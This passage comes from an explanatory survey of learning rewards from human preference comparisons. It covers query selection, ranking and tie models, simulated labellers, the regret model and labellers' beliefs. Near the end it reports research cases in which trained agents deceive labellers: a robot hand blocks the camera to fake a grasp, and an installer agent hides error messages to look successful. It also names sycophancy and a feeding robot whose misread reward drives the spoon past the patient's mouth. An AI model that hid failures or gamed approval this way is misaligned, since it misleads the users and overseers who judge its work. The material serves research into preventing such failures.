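H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty, and w is a candidate reward. The first term measures the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the labeller would be if a given candidate were correct, averaged over the candidates. For the two similar speeds, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the fast and slow reaches, the gain is 0.93 − 0.29, or about 0.65 bits. If the labeller picks the slow reach, the probability of the candidate that favours speed falls from 33% to 3%. The formula also screens out predictable questions. If all three candidates gave the first clip a 95% chance, both terms would be 0.29 and the gain would be zero.

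Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on 15 people using two simulated tasks and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in mixed order and without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also saw the behaviour that resulted from each set of answers, and they preferred the behaviour that came from the information-gain questions. Participants had ranked the relevant features beforehand to help them stay consistent, which labellers do not usually do.

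The same calculation can determine when the program should stop asking questions. If each question has a penalty, measured in bits, the program should stop once no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty.

### Distinctions that change behaviour

Every difference between candidates counts equally towards information gain, whether or not it affects what the robot does. Suppose the program could also show the robot scraping the wall in one clip and knocking over a glass in the other, and that the wall clip has a 95%, 95% and 5% chance of being preferred under the three candidates. The expected gain is 0.65 bits, the same as for the fast and slow reaches. But when the robot can avoid both obstacles, the same slow route is best under both cautious candidates, so telling them apart would not change what it does.

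Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose the question after which the remaining candidates are expected to be most alike in the respects that matter. The designer supplies a function f that measures how alike two rewards are, and the program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{w, w'}\left[f(R_w, R_{w'})\right]\right]$$

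where w and w′ are two candidates drawn at random from the probabilities as updated by the answer. In the simplest case, f is 1 if both candidates recommend the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two candidates drawn for the plate-fetching robot agree 56% of the time. Asking about the fast and slow reaches raises this to an expected 91%, while asking about the wall and the glass raises it only to 64%.

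Ellis and colleagues used more detailed measures, such as whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The designer can take those comparisons from the setting where the robot will work, even if labellers only see clips from somewhere else. In one experiment, a program learned where a patient wanted a spoon held by asking about one model of robot arm, and the researchers evaluated the learned reward on another model. The method beat information gain in that experiment, in a synthetic task with 15 features, and in a test on Reddit comments. The answers in all three were simulated, and about 95% of them matched the true reward.

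How well the rule works depends on how well the designer judges which behaviour matters. If someone moves the table so that the robot has to pass close to either the wall or the glass, the question the rule skipped becomes important.

### Planning behaviour worth comparing

An agent that has never touched a drawer handle cannot supply a clip of an opening drawer, however well the program selects pairs. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, therefore plan the agent's behaviour with the comparisons in mind. Their program learns to predict what each action will do, imagines many short sequences of actions, and looks for the one with the highest score:

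$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\left(\hat{r}_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\hat{q}_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\right)$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the learned reward at step t, and $\hat{q}_H$ estimates the return after the last imagined step. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the effects of actions and the later return, and the λ terms weight these uncertainties. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. To choose pairs for labelling, the program searches all the stored behaviour for those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Once the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

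UBP2 averaged a 76.1% success rate over all of training on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. A version without the uncertainty terms or its method of choosing pairs averaged 62.6%, and two earlier methods that do not plan averaged 61.6% and 60.8%. UBP2's advantage was largest at opening a drawer, where it averaged 77.7% and none of the others reached 44%. Both earlier methods did slightly better than UBP2 at pressing a coffee machine's button.

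Nabail and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. The average barely fell, to 75.5%, without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward. It fell to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertainty about the effects of actions, and to 69.3% without the special choice of pairs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from exploring the environment more thoroughly, which would help even with a known reward. Success at opening a door fell to 0.1% when they picked pairs by a single network's uncertainty, although the same kind of rule had worked well on the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*. A simulated labeller used the true reward to answer every question.

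### Ties and rankings

Instead of counting a tie as half a vote for each clip, as Christiano and colleagues did, Bıyık and colleagues gave ties their own probability, using a number δ for the smallest difference the labeller can perceive:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R_B - R_A}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \left(e^{2\delta} - 1\right) P(A)\,P(B)$$

With δ = 1, the labeller declares a tie 46% of the time when the two clips have equal rewards, and 10% of the time when the rewards differ by 3. With δ = 0, ties disappear and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. In simulations, allowing ties consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It also helped volume removal, since a pair of identical clips was no longer the ideal question under that method, but learning was still faster with information gain.

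A labeller can also rank several clips at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R_j}}$$

If three clips have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking the best one first is 0.67, and the chance of then picking the middle one is 0.73. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of 0.49. With two clips, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

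A ranking of five clips implies ten pairwise preferences, and some programs fit those pairs separately. This treats the pairs as independent, although a labeller who misjudges one clip may rank it wrongly against several others. Ranking is also harder for people than comparing two clips, particularly when the differences are subtle.

### Simulated labellers

Most of these results rest on simulated answers, because a program can label thousands of pairs instantly. Before *B-Pref*, the usual simulated labeller always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues added five imperfect ones, each with a single flaw:

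| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true partial return |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the partial returns are close |
| Myopic | Counts each step 10% less than the one after it |

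The myopic labeller represents a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. It gives a step ten places before the end only 35% as much weight as the last step. Later work, including *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy answers, has reused these labellers.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods generally learned well from the oracle and from the labellers that could skip or declare ties. On the four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better results than the oracle's perfect answers. One likely reason is that the oracle has to name a winner even when the difference is negligible, so the reward model learns to give different scores to clips that should score about the same.

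Wrong answers hurt performance much more. Both methods often performed poorly with the stochastic labeller and with the one that reversed 10% of its answers. Label smoothing, a standard technique that trains a network to make less confident predictions, did not solve the problem.

Results with perfect labels therefore overstate how well a method would work with people, probably most of all for methods that choose difficult questions. An oracle can always tell 4.9 from 5.1 metres per second, but a person would be guessing, so repeatedly choosing such questions would cause labelling errors with people but not in simulation. In the 2017 Atari experiments, too, human labels were often less useful than simulated ones.

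Even the flawed labellers are easier to learn from than many people. Their answers all derive from the true reward, and the mistake labeller reverses its answers regardless of what is in the clip, so its errors should largely average out with enough labels. Consistent departures from the true reward, such as the contractors' penalty for deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, would not average out.

### Labellers who disagree

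Large projects need many labellers, and their answers will conflict. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated this with 100 scripted labellers per task. Each had a randomly chosen noise level, degree of short-sightedness, error rate (up to 20%) and threshold for declaring a tie. With these labellers, PEBBLE scored about half as much on a walking task as it did with a perfect labeller, and it failed to learn a workable policy for the four-legged robot.

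Xue and colleagues addressed this by limiting how much information about each step the reward model can use. Their network first converts a step into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, then computes the reward from a sample of those numbers. A penalty pulls every distribution towards the same fixed one, so the network learns to treat two steps differently only if this improves its fit to the labels enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty had to be unusually strong. On a running task, the agent's score rose from about 200 to 400 and then nearly 600 as the penalty's weight increased from 1 to 10 and then 100. With this change, PEBBLE performed nearly as well on most of the six tasks as it did with a perfect labeller.

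However, all 100 annotators had the same true reward and differed only in how accurately they reported it. Real labellers may want different things. Suppose 60% of them prefer a fast robot and 40% a slow one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this with a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, just as it would for one person with a slight preference for speed. An agent maximising that reward will choose the fast behaviour every time, and the reward model keeps no record that 40% of labellers preferred the slow one. A program can only detect such a split if it tracks who gave each answer.

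### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so researchers can describe a task to it in words and ask which of two images shows more progress. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 system, trained reward models on such comparisons of single frames. This worked better than asking the model for numerical scores, so comparisons appear to have the same advantage with these models as they do with people.

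Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five frames at a time. A simulated robot arm practised three tasks for 100,000 steps each. After an initial period of exploration, the model answered four questions every 500 steps. The table gives the average success rate over five runs. The oracle baseline used the simulator's information instead of the model's labels.

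| Labels | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one request each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two requests each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
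| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The model's labels were good enough to train an agent to open the drawer. On the other two tasks, most methods had less than half the oracle's success rate, and the best were only slightly above half. The table gives no clear reason to prefer rankings. Results varied greatly between runs, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between fitting whole rankings and splitting them into pairs. They measured task success, so the figures do not show how many individual rankings were wrong.

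The researchers also had to make the tasks easy to see. They chose tasks whose completion is obvious in a picture, set up a camera angle for each, and made the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. The models they tried were sensitive to the camera's position and did poorly on grasping tasks. In preliminary tests, a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy, even on a task that only required the arm to reach a target.

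A still frame also leaves out movement. It can show that a door is closed but not whether the robot slammed it, and it is of little use for judging a gait. A vision-language model can produce more labels at little cost and without fatigue affecting them, but more labels may not correct its errors. If it consistently mislabels how far a button is pressed when the camera is at one angle, it will probably do so in thousands of frames, and the reward model will learn the mistake as part of the task.

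## What people judge when they compare two clips

The standard preference formula assumes that people compare the reward collected within each clip. Knox and colleagues challenge this with two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car starts out in danger of crashing and escapes with only a scrape.

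Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash, −5 for a scrape and 0 for everything else. The clip of the car heading for the wall has a partial return of 0, and the clip of the car that escapes has −5. The formula therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 99% of the time. Most people would probably prefer the escape, because they can see that the first car is about to crash and that the second began in a bad position.

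The same problem arises in any task where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess, football or reaching a goal quickly. If every step has a reward of −1, a robot that takes two steps towards its goal and one that takes two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. The formula predicts that people will be indifferent between them.

### Regret

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. Let V\*(s) be the highest return the agent can expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the return it can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment σ is

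$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Each term is 0 if the action was one of the best available and positive otherwise. If nothing in the task is random, the intermediate values cancel and the formula becomes

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $R_\sigma$ is the partial return. Regret is then the return available at the start, minus what the agent collected and what it can still collect afterwards.

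| Clip | Best return available at the start | Reward in the clip | Best return available at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that walks away from its goal loses 2 with each step, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the extra distance, so its regret is 4. The robot that walks towards the goal has no regret.

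The regret preference model replaces summed rewards with regret in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

The two models agree when nothing is random, both clips begin in the same state and both continue to the end of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated comparisons of whole trajectories in their work on repairing rewards because labelling short segments by partial return would have produced answers that people do not give.

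The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was still a poor decision. In the earlier gamble, where a loss is worth −10, a labeller who compared outcomes without error gave the same answers whether a win was worth 11 or 9. A labeller who compares regret prefers the gamble if a win is worth 11, even when the gamble loses, and prefers the safe action if a win is worth 9, even when the gamble wins.

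### What regret reveals and what it demands

Comparisons of partial return sometimes cannot identify the best policies, as an earlier section explained. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons of regret can always identify them, given unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips of a fixed length.

The proof relies on a clip's regret being 0 when every action in it is optimal and positive otherwise. The clips that no other clip beats are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions. Together they show every optimal action in every state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces all the answers must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

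This works for labellers who make mistakes, as long as they choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time. It also solves the problem of the missing constant, because any constant that makes wandering optimal also gives walking to the goal a positive regret. A program that learned such a constant would predict the wrong answers and could correct its mistake.

However, labellers have to do more under this model. They have to recognise a good decision, so they need some idea of what else the agent could have done and what would have happened. A beginner watching a few moves of a chess game may have no idea of either. Labellers also have to prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a bad decision that happened to work. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

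Regret is also harder to compute, because the best available return changes with the reward function. An exact calculation would require solving the task again after each small update to the reward. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how much of each feature, such as coins or brick road, each policy would collect from each state. Multiplying these amounts by a candidate reward's weights and adding the results gives each policy's return, and the highest of these returns approximates the best available return. This method was still slower than fitting partial returns, and in this form it works only if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

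### The delivery-van study

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants judged clips of a delivery van moving around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. It loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some squares contain a coin that adds 1 or a roadblock that subtracts 1.

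The researchers presented these rewards as sums of money, which participants learned by driving the van in short games. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability for the recorded answer |
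|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them very well. Part of the remaining loss was unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and the loss on a tie is never below 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

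Knox and colleagues then divided the comparisons into training sets of various sizes and learned a reward function from each set under both models. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to a nearly optimal policy, although the regret model's policy was usually slightly better. The choice of model mattered more with about 18 to 90 comparisons, where the regret model reached a nearly optimal policy more often.

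The researchers collected the comparisons in two rounds, and they ran the second only to help the partial-return model. With data from the first round alone, that model produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

In other respects the setting may have favoured regret. Participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, including the destination, so they could easily tell whether the van was making progress. A labeller watching 1.7 seconds of an unfamiliar video game has much less information. Still, the Enduro labellers who favoured progress towards overtaking also seem to have considered more than the points in a clip.

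People's judgements can also depart from the true reward for reasons that may be unrelated to regret. In a robotics study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw the total true reward above each clip to help them decide close comparisons. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the robot's movements in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect.

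### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge regret, it is puzzling that programs that assume partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models add up a number for each step and put the difference between the two sums into the same curve. Under the regret model, the number is the optimal advantage:

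$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage of an action is the negative of its regret for a single step. If people judge clips by regret, a program that fits the standard formula to their answers will therefore learn an approximation of the advantage, even though its designers call the result a reward.

The mistake would be harmless if the program learned the advantage exactly. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so the agent maximises its return by always choosing the best action. For the robot walking to its goal, each step towards the goal would earn 0 and each step away would earn −2. The robot could tell from the reward for a single step whether that step was a good one. Under the true reward every step earns −1, so the robot has to reach the goal to find out. The advantage is the true reward with potential-based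 shaping added, using V\* as the potential. In simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward.

Small errors in the learned values cause problems. Suppose the program gives each good step 0.1 instead of 0. A robot that can go round in a loop of such steps will then score higher by circling than by finishing. If the program gives each good step −0.1, the robot will score higher by ending the run, even in a task where it should carry on.

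The 2023 paper tested whether the total reward of the most rewarding loop could predict this kind of failure. In 1,080 runs with simulated labels, it compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned values with one that chose the action with the highest value at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue past the end of a run, the remedy described earlier for the missing constant, moved the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not fully remove the error.

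Choosing the highest value at each step avoids the problem of loops and makes further reinforcement learning unnecessary. It also gives a new way to interpret how language models are trained on comparisons. Developers usually treat a whole response as one action and ignore later turns of the conversation. That practice is hard to justify if the learned number is a reward, because rewards are meant to accumulate over time. If the number is an advantage, the response with the highest value is the right choice, because an advantage already accounts for what follows.

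However, an advantage is less useful than a reward when the environment changes. An advantage depends on what each action leads to, so a new obstacle can make it wrong while the reward stays correct.

### Training a policy directly

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Joey Hejna and colleagues, uses the regret model to train a policy without learning a reward function. It relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds an entropy bonus for varied actions to the agent's reward. The best policy π\* then chooses actions with probabilities that reveal their advantages:

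$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here α sets the size of the bonus. The program can therefore replace the unknown advantage in the preference formula with the log-probability of an action under the policy it is training. Leaving out the discount factor, this gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_A \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)}}{e^{\sum_A \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)} + e^{\sum_B \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)}}$$

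Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two actions. The current policy would choose the actions in clip A with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B, so the program predicts that the labeller will prefer A 80% of the time. If the labeller prefers B, training makes B's actions more likely relative to A's.

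This is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of clips. It doesn't need a reward model, an estimate of future returns or new experience. The missing constant is also no longer a problem, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so the program cannot raise them all together.

The formula compares the clips only with each other, so training can also reduce the loss by making the actions in both clips less likely, as long as the probabilities of the rejected actions fall more. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version that measures each probability relative to a reference policy, which keeps the new policy closer to existing behaviour. Unlike PAWS, neither version needs a separate advantage function.

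### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get labellers to answer in the way the preference model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit the labellers. They wanted to change how labellers express their preferences without changing what those labellers want the agent to achieve.

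The researchers used the delivery van again and taught every participant the true rewards. In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's partial return, others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. They didn't tell participants to use the numbers, but participants' answers still moved towards the model behind the number they saw. Nobody could use this display in a real project because it requires the true reward.

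The second experiment trained participants to calculate partial return or regret themselves. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers also repeated the training experiment, switching participants to an unfamiliar spaceship task before the comparisons. They repeated the question experiment on a map with tunnels that sent the van to a random location.

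| Change | Target model | People with the change / control | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
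| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |

The model in the last row adds the reward in a clip to the improvement in the van's prospects, so it counts good and bad luck. It matches regret when nothing is random. The question designed to move people towards this model was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" It did not do so significantly, but it did move them towards regret.

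Training people to judge clips by partial return made their answers fit the partial-return model much better, but the rewards learned from those answers did comparatively badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what partial returns can reveal about the best policy. Getting labellers to fit a model more closely therefore helps little if the model discards information that the program needs.

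Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship task. Participants trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than those trained in partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret fairly closely. Their answers fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

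The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the column before it. The researchers judged improvement by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test, and most groups had only nine or ten people. In the spaceship task, for example, the regret group's learned rewards improved even though its answers had not moved measurably towards the model, so the improvement may have come from chance differences between small groups.

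### Beliefs about what happens next

The regret model assumes that labellers know what would follow each action. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) examines what happens when labellers are wrong about this. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares a short path to the left with a longer path towards the treasure. The person may prefer the left path if they believe that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right.

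Suppose the labeller believes the grid wraps around in this way, but it doesn't. If a program applies the regret model using the correct layout, and assumes the labeller knows that layout too, it will wrongly infer that the labeller favours going left because the left edge itself is highly rewarding.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

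The first part is the partial return. V is the labeller's estimate of how much reward will follow the final state, and it may be wrong. The program learns r and V together and trains the agent only on r. In the treasure example, the mistaken belief about the left edge becomes part of V. In chess, V can reflect a labeller's belief that capturing the queen usually leads to a win, while r rewards only the win.

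The program can separate r from V because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the person's answer depends only on r. The paper's main theorem shows that if r and V together reproduce all of a person's choices, then r correctly expresses the person's goals. The theorem assumes that the person imagines every clip continuing according to one fixed set of beliefs, and that where a clip ends has no permanent effect on the imagined future.

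The paper also works out which combinations of labeller and learning model would recover the goal from unlimited data, when the program knows how the environment works:

| How the labeller chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
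| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

To test the method with limited data, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two labellers with the same goal on a grid of 25 squares. One believed the grid wrapped around and the other didn't. The method recovered nearly the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the labellers' expectations influenced their choices more, and faster when both clips ended in the same square.

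That is a lot of comparisons for such a small task. The program had to learn a separate number for every square. A neural network might need fewer comparisons by treating similar states alike, but the experiment did not test this. Two other proposals also take the future into account. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between partial return and regret so that labellers need to know less about how the environment works. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who judge unfinished reasoning imagine how it is likely to continue.

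The evidence that real labellers use bootstrapped return is weak. Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that their reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually came before success. But the labels in that case were simulated and counted only the reward inside each clip, so human expectations cannot explain what the model learned.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

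A labeller may know the environment well and still misjudge the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will sometimes swerve, the labeller should prefer the longer road, even when both clips show flawless driving.

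The model from Dandekar and colleagues keeps the regret formula but measures each action's advantage assuming the agent will afterwards behave as the labeller expects, which may be far from optimal. They argue that labellers should ideally judge by what the agent will be able to do after training. In a simplified setting, they also prove that if a wrong belief leads the labeller to misjudge the value of an action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 1 could reduce expected return by up to 100.

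They tested the idea on a small grid with cliffs. The agent took a random action some of the time, and a simulated labeller judged clips on the basis of its own assumption about how often this happened. The researchers trained the agent with contrastive preference learning and measured its average return:

| Randomness the labeller assumed | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
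| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs about how often the agent acted randomly gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, for which a labeller who assumed perfection did better than one who knew the truth. For the two agents that acted randomly most often, correct beliefs improved the return by only 0.37 and 1.09 over assuming perfection. Underestimating the agent did more harm, since a perfect agent lost more than half its return whenever the labeller expected any randomness.

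Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their answers. Before comparing clips from a driving simulator, one group watched a car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Each of the 15 pairs of clips showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The researchers excluded many people for failing attention and quality checks, which left 46 per group in the analysis.

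People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The researchers also counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. In written comments, people who had watched the crash expressed a lower opinion of the car's skills, which supports the proposed explanation. The crash may also have made them more cautious about driving in general.

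The researchers recommend showing labellers representative clips of the agent's current behaviour before they answer. Labellers already see some of this behaviour when labelling continues throughout training. The researchers warn that selecting only flattering clips would manipulate labellers instead of informing them.

### Labellers who see only part of the scene

All the models so far assume that the labeller can see what happened in the clip. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work with Christiano describes a case where this assumption failed. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera. It appeared to have grasped the object, and labellers preferred those clips. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

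The labellers had accurately reported what they saw, and the agent had learned to produce clips that looked good to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this problem. In the paper's model, a labeller forms a belief about what probably happened and chooses the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. A program that assumes the labeller saw everything will train the agent to maximise the return the labeller believes it achieved.

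In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver while the user sees only a log. Suppose the installation fails half the time. Success is worth 6 and leaves the log empty. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4, but the agent can also hide the message, which makes the failure worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. If the user believes that an empty log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure, they value it at 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8.

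| Policy | True expected return | Return the user believes it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Show error messages | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 0.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Hide error messages | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 | 4.8 |

Training on this user's comparisons favours hiding the errors, even though showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Ordinary reward maximisation is enough to produce it, even if the agent has no intent to deceive.

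Greater suspicion doesn't necessarily help. If the agent always hides errors, half of its empty logs conceal a failure. A user who knows this will value an empty log at 0, so an agent that hides errors will seem to achieve 0 on average. An agent that shows errors will seem to achieve −2 on average, because the user distrusts its empty logs too. With these numbers, showing errors would score higher only if the user believed that more than 83% of empty logs conceal a failure.

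An agent can also make its work look better in a way that lowers the work's true value, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Suppose a quiet installation is worth 6, but the user can't see that it was done properly and values it at 4. A detailed log would show that it was done properly, but would clutter the screen and reduce the true value to 5. Training on the user's answers will favour the detailed log because the user values the installation at 5 with the log and 4 without it.

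One remedy is to give the learning program information about what the labeller could see and probably believed. In the driver example, the program would then treat the user's value of 4.8 for an empty log as an average over successes and hidden failures. It would fit rewards for those two outcomes that produce this average, instead of rewarding the empty log itself.

However, many pairs of rewards produce the same average. A reward of 6 for success and −6 for a hidden failure gives 4.8, but so does a reward of 5 for success and 3 for a hidden failure. With the second pair, the agent would still prefer to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues show that modelling the labeller's view sometimes recovers the true return, apart from a constant, and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove. The program also needs an accurate account of the labeller's beliefs,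 which is difficult to obtain.

Another remedy is to show the labeller more evidence. A second camera would show the gap between the robot hand and the object, and a test of whether the driver works would separate successes from hidden failures. This helps only if the labeller can interpret the extra evidence, so it does not solve the problem of work that is too difficult for people to judge. A language model can also still win approval by telling users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy.

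## What happens when an agent optimises a learned reward

An agent can fail even when labellers see everything in the clips and answer correctly. Labellers can only compare the behaviour they are shown, and the reward model is usually accurate on similar behaviour. The labels do not determine how unfamiliar behaviour should be scored, so the model may score it far too high or far too low. An agent often loses little by avoiding behaviour that is scored too low, but if it discovers behaviour that is scored much too high, training will reinforce it.

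*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm trained to bring a spoon of food to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it forward also brought it closer to the mouth. A reward for moving forward therefore fitted the labels about as well as a reward for getting close. The two rewards differ only once the spoon has passed the mouth, which happened in few of the recorded runs. The reward model learned to reward forward movement, and the trained robot pushed the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

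Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the data instead of on what makes the behaviour good.

### Three robot tasks

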